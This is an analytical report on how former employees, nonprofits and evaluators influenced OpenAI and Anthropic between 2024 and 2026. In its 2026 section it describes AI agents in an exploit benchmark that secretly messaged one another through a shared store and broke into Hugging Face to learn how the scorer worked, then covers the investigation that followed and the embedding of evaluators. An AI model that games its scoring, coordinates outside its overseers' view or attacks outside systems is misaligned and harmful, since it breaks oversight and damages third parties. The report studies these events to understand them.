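| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI adopts the equity provision, according to its strategy chief, Jason Kwon |
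| 10 April 2023 | Altman signs company documents that allow OpenAI to cancel vested equity |
| April 2024 | Kokotajlo resigns and refuses to sign. Kwon later says his team noticed the provision at about this time |
| 29 April 2024 | OpenAI is still issuing exit papers with the old terms |
| 17 May 2024 | Vox reveals the agreements |
| 18 May 2024 | Altman apologises and says OpenAI is changing the wording |
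| 22 May 2024 | Vox publishes the leaked documents, and staff question executives |
| 23 May 2024 | OpenAI writes to former employees to release most of them |

*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), published on 17 May, described OpenAI's lifelong ban on criticism by former employees and the threat to their vested equity. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. People close to the company told Piper they understood this to be a change of policy. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the next day that he hadn't known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He invited former staff worried about an old agreement to contact him, so anyone who wanted to criticise OpenAI would first have had to ask him.

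The second report made Altman's apology harder to believe. Kwon had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign or lose their equity, and Altman had signed the documents that gave the company its power over shares. Executives do sign long legal documents without reading every clause, but several of them would have had to miss a provision that an employment lawyer called "egregious and unusual".

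While Piper was preparing that report, OpenAI emailed her a broader promise to contact former employees and release them from their non-disparagement obligations. It did so on 23 May. CNBC, which saw the message, reports that OpenAI also said it would no longer enforce clauses against recruiting its staff. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the release covered most former employees. It excluded those with mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise them. By OpenAI's account, it had cancelled nobody's equity, whether or not they signed, so Kokotajlo had kept his after all.

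### Why OpenAI gave way

OpenAI's best defence is that it was already correcting the mistake. Kwon told staff that his team had caught the provision about a month earlier, and Altman said work on the paperwork was under way. If so, people who left later in 2024 might have received better terms even without press coverage. But the company was still sending out the old terms at the end of April. Correcting future paperwork also wouldn't have released people who had already signed, and OpenAI offered to release them all only when Piper was about to publish the documents.

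Pressure from current staff is another possible cause. The first report set off what Piper's sources called a firestorm inside the company. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reports that Altman, Kwon and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, answered questions about the agreements at a staff meeting on 22 May. Most of these employees would leave one day and had their own equity to think about. They had also shown their collective power during the board crisis six months earlier. Their anger probably influenced the executives, but it was a response to the first report and therefore part of that report's effect.

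Legal action came too late to explain the decision. Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* gives 1 July as the date of the whistleblowers' letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). OpenAI's lawyers may have seen the risk in May, but when one former employee had challenged the terms privately through a lawyer, OpenAI had only changed its threat.

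Kokotajlo and Piper were *decisive* in getting OpenAI to release former staff from their non-disparagement agreements. Without them, OpenAI might have quietly improved its forms, but it probably would not have written to past employees that month to release them.

Officials then made it harder for OpenAI to break its promises. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, asked the company for copies of the revised agreements. The Office of Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, published a letter asking whether OpenAI would enforce the old agreements and whether it would stop using tender offers to punish critics. On tender offers, OpenAI said only that it had never cancelled vested equity, which did not answer the question. The Portland Press Herald (2024) quoted a company spokesperson's response to Grassley's letter. The quoted response said that OpenAI had voided non-disparagement provisions in May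 for "all current and former employees", but did not mention the exception for mutual agreements. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports lab employees who raise concerns, notes that nobody has publicly disclosed whether the SEC complaint led to any action.

### The end of the Superalignment team

The exit agreements cost OpenAI little to change. Critics who wanted it to spend more on safety research did much worse.

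OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, under Sutskever and Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Leike first announced his departure by writing only "I resigned", then explained on 17 May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The same day, a source confirmed to CNBC that OpenAI had disbanded the team and was moving some members elsewhere in the company. Leike's public criticism did not bring the team back, and the departure of both its leaders had made it easier to close.

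Fortune reported that month that the team never received the promised computing power. The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it was for a fifth of what OpenAI had in mid-2023. If the company's computing power grew tenfold over the four years, that amount would be only 2% of the total by the end.

When senators asked about the pledge, Kwon answered that OpenAI would uphold it, but nobody outside the company could check this. BNN Bloomberg (2024) describes the promise in his letter as 20% of computing resources for "safety-related research" over multiple years. OpenAI now said it had made the commitment to safety work in general rather than to the Superalignment team. Work on making ChatGPT refuse harmful requests might then count, although the team's job had been to prepare for far more powerful systems.

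Fortune (2024) listed eight more researchers who had left by late August, including John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder. Schulman and Leike both went to Anthropic, which strengthened safety research at a competitor. Their resignations may also have put some pressure on OpenAI as an employer, but they didn't restore what Leike had complained about losing.

Interconnects' *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*, an essay from autumn 2024, attributes the broken pledge to money. OpenAI could set aside a fifth of its computing power when it was a research company, but not once it faced strong competitors and needed investors to pay for models that might cost $100 billion. If this is right, a resignation letter was a weak way to influence the company, because it did not reduce the company's need for capital.

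### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven were former OpenAI employees, and four were current OpenAI employees who signed anonymously. The signatories argued that employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, because governments had little oversight and the companies kept most of their information about risks private.

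They asked every frontier lab to accept four principles. OpenAI's record on each is mixed.

| Request | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Ban agreements against risk-related criticism, and don't use equity to punish critics | Mostly met before the letter, except for mutual agreements |
| Set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Partly met. OpenAI opened an anonymous line in April 2024, but its own staff handle the reports |
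| Let staff raise concerns in public, while protecting trade secrets | Partly met through the end of most non-disparagement terms |
| Don't punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels fail | Not met |

The last request was the most controversial. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, supported protection for whistleblowers but thought this principle would let safety staff reveal secrets whenever they judged it right. He warned that product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. The signatories did say that if there was an adequate process for raising concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, employees should use it first. But in a dispute, the employee would probably be the one to decide whether the process was adequate. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) repeated that current and former employees may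 not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects.

The letter also said little about what the signatories had seen. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo in the accompanying press coverage, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer acknowledged that confidentiality agreements may explain why the accusations were so thin. The signatories made the same point about these agreements, but readers still had no way to judge how bad things were.

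In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier lab to publish its internal whistleblowing policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) describes how the company later expanded the policy from three pages to 13, with a separate category for AI safety concerns and a promise to acknowledge reports within two business days. AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations and judged that the new version at least partly addressed eight of them. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before it received the recommendations, much as it had said about its exit papers.

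By then OpenAI also had a legal reason to act. Drew points out in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act both protect employees who report problems. But AIWI found that the policy had no clear appeal process and didn't commit OpenAI to some steps that SB 53 requires, such as monthly updates to the person who made a report. The verdict on the "Right to Warn" letter is *no influence shown*, since OpenAI met the first request before the signatories published the letter and later improvements had other plausible causes.

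### The plan to end non-profit control

OpenAI began as a charity, and from 2019 the charity controlled a business that could raise money from investors. In December 2024 the company proposed to turn that business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider a stated public purpose. The charity would receive valuable shares and spend money on causes such as health and education, but would no longer control the business. Investors wanted a simpler structure, and part of OpenAI's next funding round depended on getting one.

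On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge for permission to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Fortune (2025) reports that Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, filed the request for them. The employees accused OpenAI of betraying the mission that had attracted them. Unlike outside critics, they could describe how the company had used non-profit control to recruit people.

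One of the twelve, Todor Markov, called Altman "a person of low integrity" in a sworn declaration and said he had lied to employees about his part in the exit agreements. Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, so readers had a reason to discount his opinion of Altman. But after the 2024 dispute, critics could ask why anyone should rely on Altman's assurances about the charity if he had misled staff about their own contracts. It was also safer for former staff to make this argument because OpenAI had released them from the agreements' non-disparagement terms.

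OpenAI replied that its non-profit would remain and that it was adopting the same corporate structure as Anthropic, where some of the former employees now worked. The comparison was a fair point against anyone who trusted Anthropic, but it didn't address the complaint that a charity was about to give up control of its most important asset.

Later in April, ten former employees, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, and the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart were among the signatories of an open letter called "Not For Private Gain". They asked the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, to keep the charity in control. An attorney general supervises charities and can go to court if one gives away its assets or abandons its purpose, which neither the former employees nor their friends at the company had the power to do.

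### OpenAI's change of plan

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the charity would keep control after all. Bret Taylor, the chair of the board, said the directors decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general.

The letter's signatories got the main thing they had asked for within two weeks, but a company rarely redesigns its ownership that quickly. Both attorneys general had been examining the plan since before the letter, so OpenAI already knew they might block it. A coalition of California charities and labour groups had also petitioned the state's attorney general that spring, largely over whether the charity would get a fair price. Taylor's phrase "civic leaders" fits these groups better than it fits a dozen AI researchers.

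OpenAI still converted its business into a public benefit corporation and removed the limits on investors' profits, despite critics' objections. The campaigners said the charity's control might mean little in practice. Nolan (2025) reports that in June two watchdog groups published "The OpenAI Files", a collection of legal documents, press reports and insider accounts, and called for further reforms to the company's leadership and oversight.

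The two attorneys general announced their terms on 28 October 2025. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests on questions of safety and security. A committee of the foundation can require safety measures and stop a model's release.

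| Issue | Plan of December 2024 | Terms of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | The charity gives it up | The foundation appoints and removes the directors |
| Safety decisions | Directors balance the public purpose against profit | Directors consider only the mission |
| Limits on investors' profits | Removed | Removed |

The safety terms resemble what former employees had wanted, but the officials had another reason to insist on them. In September they had written to OpenAI about deaths linked to conversations with ChatGPT, including that of a young Californian, and said its safeguards had not worked. Those deaths were reason enough to want a powerful safety committee, even for someone who had never heard of superalignment.

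The attorneys general had formal power, and they are the best explanation for both the change in May and the terms in October. Taylor's statement supports a verdict of *contributory* for outside campaigners as a whole, but it doesn't single out the former employees, and a chair has an obvious reason to thank civic leaders rather than admit that regulators might have stopped him. The former employees' letter matches the result in timing and substance, but that is weak evidence, so the verdict for them alone is *no influence shown*. The court brief is an even less likely cause, because it supported a lawsuit that OpenAI went on to win.

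### Leaving, and living nearby

The former employees did best when they could prove something specific. Piper could show readers a deadline, a threat and a signature, and every OpenAI employee could see how these might affect them. Leike's complaint about priorities was at least as important, but executives could answer it by saying, as Altman did, that the company had more work to do. Outsiders who want to change a lab's policy may get further with one document than with a general warning from a famous researcher.

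Employees who leave also lose the ability to object to a release in a meeting, see the test results and help write the next safety plan, and their knowledge goes out of date. Interconnects argues that making a widely used system such as ChatGPT somewhat safer does more good than building a perfectly safe one that nobody uses, so safety researchers should consider staying. Kokotajlo could fairly reply that he had tried talking to Altman and it hadn't worked. His resignation gave him a public voice, as Jacob Coxon's did at Anthropic in 2026, but it also left one fewer person inside OpenAI who shared his concerns.

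Living near OpenAI seems to have made little difference. Piper could have received the leaked papers in any city, and Lessig, the senators and one of the two attorneys general worked on the other side of the country. The critics' knowledge and credibility came from their years at OpenAI. Friendships in the Bay Area may have helped them find one another and decide to speak, though former colleagues can usually contact each other anyway.

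Leopold Aschenbrenner's case suggests that contact with outsiders could even put an employee's job at risk. OpenAI dismissed him from the Superalignment team in spring 2024. By his account, he had sent the board a memo about weak security, and the company then searched his communications. It accused him of leaking because he had shared a planning document with outside researchers for comment. He says he had removed the confidential parts and that colleagues often shared such documents. OpenAI has denied that it dismissed him for raising concerns. Whoever is right, other employees learned that asking a friend outside the company for advice could later count against them.

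## The calls to slow down in summer and autumn 2026

In the summer of 2026, two years after accusing Aschenbrenner of leaking, OpenAI let outside researchers read more than a thousand unredacted records of its AI agents at work, because those agents had broken into another company's computers. The break-in was followed by a series of public calls to prepare for slower AI development, some from the heads of the labs.

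| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a worldwide mechanism to pause AI development |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets |
| 21 July | OpenAI reveals that its agents were responsible |
| 28 July | Lab employees publish the letter "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 29 July | METR and Redwood Research agree terms with OpenAI for an investigation |
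| 26 August | The investigators and OpenAI publish separate reports |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Sam Altman matches his pledge on evaluators |
| 29 September | Six technology companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces that METR has started work inside the company |
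| 16 November | OpenAI signs agreements with four evaluators |

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were working through ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software through one particular flaw. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the test's designers estimate that the intended flaw is useless against 30–40% of the targets. Agents given an impossible task looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found they could leave each other messages in a shared software store, and about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

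Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI team saw an agent use such a message board about a month before 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff decided the test could continue. An outsider with friends at OpenAI might have heard about these warnings early, but the people who could have stopped the test knew about them and misjudged the danger.

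According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own test. OpenAI was therefore in legal danger as soon as it understood what had happened. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states had asked it to preserve documents.

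OpenAI paused some of its training and delayed its next model, Astra. Altman said the attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Several outside safety experts thought the episode might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company had pledged to stop development until it had better controls. At the end of July, OpenAI had not confirmed whether the threshold had been crossed. If the policy did affect the pause, the people in Berkeley who first worked out what such policies should contain deserve some of the credit. But the attack is enough to explain the pause, so the verdict is *no influence shown*.

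### A letter that a lab helped to write

"Pacing the Frontier," signed by employees, said that the world lacked the tools to slow AI development deliberately across the whole industry. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. The signers were especially worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

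A launch-day copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 signatories (akrolsmir, 2026). By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

Two outside nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it. The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, quotes an acknowledgement of their "organizational support". One of Guidelight's leaders is Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher. A nonprofit can, for example, collect signatures from employees of rival companies without any one lab owning the list, which none of those employees could easily do alone.

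However, the signatories made a mild request and did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The company also endorsed the idea in a statement, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that placed the need to slow down "at some point in the future". Without the drafts, it is impossible to tell whether OpenAI weakened the request. There is direct testimony that a lab influenced the letter, but no comparable evidence that the letter changed a lab's decision.

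The letter is also a poor measure of pressure from staff, because executives signed it too. Some employees went further in their own comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared a coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that people must slow the race in order to survive. Nearly a quarter of the launch-day signatories (267) were anonymous, so some employees apparently thought it risky to sign by name even though their own executives had endorsed the same position.

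The labs also had commercial reasons to like the proposal. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and investors to its rivals, but it keeps its place if everyone slows down together. The labs may also have preferred an international framework with known rules to the unpredictable restrictions they already faced. That summer, the Trump administration's export controls had led Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

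The two nonprofits contributed to the letter. The verdict on the labs' own positions is *no influence shown*, because Anthropic had called for a pause mechanism almost eight weeks earlier and OpenAI contributed to the text it endorsed.

### How METR and Redwood got in

In a detailed proposal dated 28 July, METR asked AI companies to track incidents in which agents misbehaved and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 such incidents.

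METR and Redwood reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day, and that evening three investigators arrived at its premises: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. It is unclear who approached whom first, though METR thanks OpenAI for bringing it in.

OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. The investigators' first reports noted questions and gaps in the data, which seems to have helped them get the missing material. OpenAI invited them back twice, in early and mid-August, for two more days each time. They had about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning on the first two visits and about 1,300 by the end, which they believed covered well over 95% of the relevant messages.

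The terms gave METR part of what it had wanted.

| Subject | What METR had wanted | What OpenAI allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | An investigation of the agents' behaviour and its causes | Six questions close to METR's own, and one that OpenAI added |
| Running the models | Access to the models involved | Access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but not to the research model behind most of the attack |
| Training | A study of how the behaviour arose | Out of scope |
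| Wider pattern | A check for similar incidents | Out of scope |

OpenAI said it had blocked access to the research model for its own staff too. It also excluded its safeguards, internal investigation and plans for improvement from the investigators' scope, so they could describe what the agents did but not judge how well OpenAI had responded.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from redactions noted in the text. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. Because the transcripts were too long for three people to read, it used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the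 attack, for most of the reading. METR says it noticed no lies in that model's analysis but could not be sure of catching them.

In a footnote to its report, METR says that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that it knew a report might discourage other labs from inviting investigators in. It admits that these considerations affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. Outsiders seldom admit in writing that a lab's goodwill affected how they presented their findings, and the admission makes METR a more trustworthy witness.

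Readers in the safety community noticed the limits. One commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes.

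The report was still damaging. It ran to 91 pages, against 37 for OpenAI's own, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI would have brought in outsiders anyway, since its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also mentions advisers including the security company CrowdStrike. It had to satisfy regulators and customers who no longer accepted its word alone. But METR had described the investigation it wanted, and OpenAI adopted most of the questions, so METR's influence on the decision was *contributory*.

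Being nearby helped a little, because people who live across the bay can start work the evening they reach an agreement and come back at short notice. A team from Boston could have done the same by flying in, but it would have had more trouble matching METR's record of testing the labs' models.

### Coxon leaves Anthropic

Coxon had specialised in pretraining, the first stage of building a model, when it learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. A former colleague at OpenAI called him a "normal researcher" in his concerns about safety. According to Hindustan Times, a friend once tried to persuade him to leave pretraining because it might be dangerous for the world. Outsiders in the Bay Area hope for conversations like this one, but Coxon stayed in pretraining, at least at the time.

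On 8 September he resigned and wrote on X that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He added that warnings like the Hugging Face attack had made it more realistic for American labs to agree to slow down. By The Stanford Review's count, 27 members of Congress reposted the thread, and it drew 175 million views.

Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and published his essay four days after the thread. He urged the government and the American labs to coordinate on limiting the pace of AI development, and committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay within hours.

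The four days between Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay are too little evidence for a finding beyond *no influence shown*. The timing suggests that Coxon prompted the essay, but Amodei had signed the July letter and his company had called for a pause mechanism in June, so he could have been drafting it for weeks. The resignation may have persuaded him to publish sooner or to a larger audience.

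### What the labs did about evaluators

Anthropic carried out much of its pledge within five weeks. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story published by CNA, reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover.

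Anthropic has three levels of access for evaluators. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started at this level with a review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval. METR was the only evaluator at the highest level. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

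These terms were apparently hard to get. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. On 14 October METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions. Anthropic's announcement came a day later, too soon for the proposal to have changed much, but METR had presumably been asking for similar things in private. Amodei's promise also gave METR leverage, since Anthropic needed a credible evaluator to fulfil it.

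Anthropic had other reasons to reach a deal. It had signed the White House accord, whose signatories pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators, and its stock-market listing was a month away. Investors might well want an independent check for the kind of failure that had embarrassed OpenAI. METR's influence was probably *contributory*, and stronger on the terms of access than on the decision to have evaluators.

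According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing permanent inspectors in large banks. However, bank inspectors work for an authority that can punish the bank, whereas Anthropic chose METR. METR can publish, which is valuable, but it cannot stop a release.

OpenAI moved more slowly and gave less. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the agreements OpenAI signed with four groups in November. Mowshowitz, who blogs as TheZvi, thinks all four groups are credible.

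- Apollo Research has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. It will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success. It also intends to test the systems that monitor models.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.
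- Transluce is the fourth assessor.

Apollo's terms bar it from publishing anything based on private conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Closeness to a lab is supposed to help evaluators learn important things informally, but under these terms they might be unable to tell anyone else.

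Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised on 12 September. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

Altman made that pledge in response to Amodei's, on the same day. Amodei is an outsider at OpenAI by the usual definition, and his influence on the pledge was probably decisive, because Altman would have had little reason to promise this on that Saturday without him. But Amodei influenced OpenAI as a competitor. His public promise made OpenAI look worse if it stayed silent, which is pressure that friends in Berkeley could not have applied. By November OpenAI also had the accord to satisfy, which may explain why it delivered something closer to the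 accord than to the pledge.

None of this slows AI development. According to Reuters, the companies offer outside evaluators as a way to build the technology safely without slowing it down. Evaluators might eventually supply evidence that leads to a pause, but Apollo's four months, counted from the signing, run until mid-March 2027.

### Did effective altruists coordinate the campaign?

The Stanford Review accuses Silicon Valley's effective altruists of a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. It argues that they used the Hugging Face attack, the July letter and Coxon's resignation to gain influence.

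Much of the Review's evidence consists of personal ties, including old accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum, previous employers, political donations, a marriage and a former girlfriend of Redwood's founder. Many of these ties are real, but the field is so small that a similar search would connect almost any two organisations in it, whether or not they had planned anything together. Shared funding is better evidence of coordination, since a funder can ask its grantees to cooperate. Encode AI and Redwood both received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, but the Review does not cite a request to cooperate from either funder.

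It also points to Congress, where Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI revealed the attack, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced an amended AI bill the same day. Anthropic ranked second among Lieu's campaign contributors and first among Obernolte's. Any influence these donations bought was for a frontier lab, so they are evidence about corporate lobbying more than about the safety community.

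The evidence is much stronger for Coxon's resignation. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his thread. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three accounts reposted the thread within 15 minutes. One belonged to Nathan Calvin, Encode AI's top lawyer, and another to Daniel Kokotajlo. They probably knew the thread was coming, though someone could have read the interview and gone looking for it.

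That is good evidence of a planned announcement but weak evidence that anyone planned the resignation. A person who wants the public to hear a warning will often talk to a newspaper first, agree on a time and ask friends to help spread it. The same pattern would appear if Coxon's account were true. He says he decided alone, then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety, who quickly amplified what he said. He has an obvious reason to deny that anyone prompted him to resign, but to show that he is wrong, the Review would need a message sent to him before he decided, and it has none.

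The larger charge, that effective altruists ran a secret campaign, is harder to support. Nobody in Berkeley arranged for OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face or for OpenAI's staff to let the test continue in June. If Altman helped to word the main letter, that also makes a secret campaign less plausible. The simpler explanation is that groups which had wanted a slowdown for years saw an opportunity and used it, as gun-control campaigners do after a shooting. Some of them surely discussed how to use it. Such conversations would leave few public traces, so the lack of a leaked plan doesn't prove that there was none, but the Review's evidence covers only the publicity for one man's resignation.

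The movement's influence on these events is also easy to overrate. Coxon wasn't a major figure in the safety community, and he had worked on pretraining for years despite a friend's objections. The letter's most powerful signatories were executives and chief scientists, who could see the risks in their own test results. People who wanted AI development to stop got only a request for tools that might one day slow it, and later some outside evaluators, which would be a small result for a campaign directed by effective altruists.

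### The attacks on effective altruism

The Trump administration attacked effective altruism anyway. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a mid-September post from the Department of War that began "Americanism, not effective altruism". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to force the military into submission. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, called its ideology "dangerous".

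Forlini describes this as a way to discredit wider fears about AI before they lead to laws. Effective altruism was an easy target for officials because its members are few, highly educated and mostly left-leaning, and some hold views on other subjects, such as open borders, that annoy conservatives. The movement's many ties to the labs also let officials present a warning from Anthropic as the beliefs of a small sect.

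The administration would probably have opposed a slowdown whoever had proposed it. It feared losing ground to China and hurting a stock market that depended heavily on AI companies. Trump said the only guardrail the United States needed was a "strong and smart" president. China, which has no reason to care about personal ties in the Bay Area, dismissed the American executives' concerns as "fearmongering". Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, praised Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. A slowdown would hurt Nvidia's chip sales.

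Other critics thought the largest labs wanted regulations that would favour them. People would suspect this of any industry leader who asked for rules, even one without close ties to outsiders. But close ties made it easier to extend the suspicion to people outside the labs. A critic who distrusted Anthropic would have less reason to distrust METR if METR's staff had no friends at the labs.

The Stanford Review notes that Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, who once lived with Amodei, and cites this as a sign of a network pushing for a slowdown. But Christiano now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company she investigated, so a sceptic could as easily worry that she would be too gentle with OpenAI. Nothing in the report suggests that she was, and much of it is embarrassing to the company. Still, a reader who knows about the marriage has to consider it, which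 would not be necessary with an investigator from outside this circle.

The attacks do not seem to have calmed the public. Forlini reports that hostility to AI appeared to grow after they began, and cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. One poll can't show what people would have thought without the attacks, and Coxon's warning was widely reported in the same weeks. Still, the poll suggests that calling a fear "effective altruism" is a weak answer to it, perhaps because most people have no opinion of effective altruism.

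The labs' visible closeness to the AI safety community therefore probably made their warnings easier to dismiss for people who already wanted to dismiss them. Some of those people run the government whose help the letter's signatories had asked for, so the closeness may have done harm even if it changed few minds. Anthropic's work with Accenture and its early talks with Hugging Face could bring in evaluators who are clearly not effective altruists, although Anthropic would still choose them.

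## How labs shape the safety community

A lab has more to offer a safety researcher than the researcher has to offer a lab. It can provide a job, shares, a reference, early access to a powerful model and the respect of people the researcher admires. Anyone who criticises the lab may lose some of these, so the lab can influence its critics without asking them for anything. By contrast, the officials who attacked effective altruism in 2026 thought the movement was steering Anthropic.

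### Jobs, references and models

At the opening price on Anthropic's first day of trading, its 5,300 employees were worth an average of $59 million on paper, according to d'Ancona's *Inside the cult of Anthropic* (2026). About 600 of them had more than $100 million each, which pulls the average far above what a recent hire could expect. Still, no non-profit in Berkeley can offer its staff even a small chance of making that much.

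Labs also influence people they haven't hired. The MATS fellowship pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, including some from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme, and MATS made roughly 120 offers. Mentors ranked the applicants they wanted, so anyone hoping to work with a lab researcher had a reason to propose something that researcher would like. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, some of them from labs, to learn how to prepare fellows for the available jobs. Training programmes should consult employers, but doing so gives employers a say in what newcomers learn.

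Fellows want lab jobs much more often than they get them. When MATS followed up with participants in a spring 2024 extension, it found that most had been aiming for a frontier lab, but it found no clear case of anyone with that plan succeeding. A third were doing independent research, 22% were taking PhDs and 6% worked at technical safety organisations. Judging by the percentages, the group was probably only about 18 people, so these figures are a poor guide to later years. But hoping for a lab job can make a researcher careful even if no offer comes.

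MATS says about 80% of all its alumni work directly in AI safety or security, but this figure, like Constellation's, doesn't separate labs from non-profits. A few alumni end up building the models. In a 2024 MATS survey, two described jobs at Anthropic that involved pretraining, the work Jacob Coxon later gave up. In 2025, MATS asked 123 alumni what they had gained, and 21 mentioned a reference from their mentor. Such references give fellows another reason to stay on good terms with mentors at labs.

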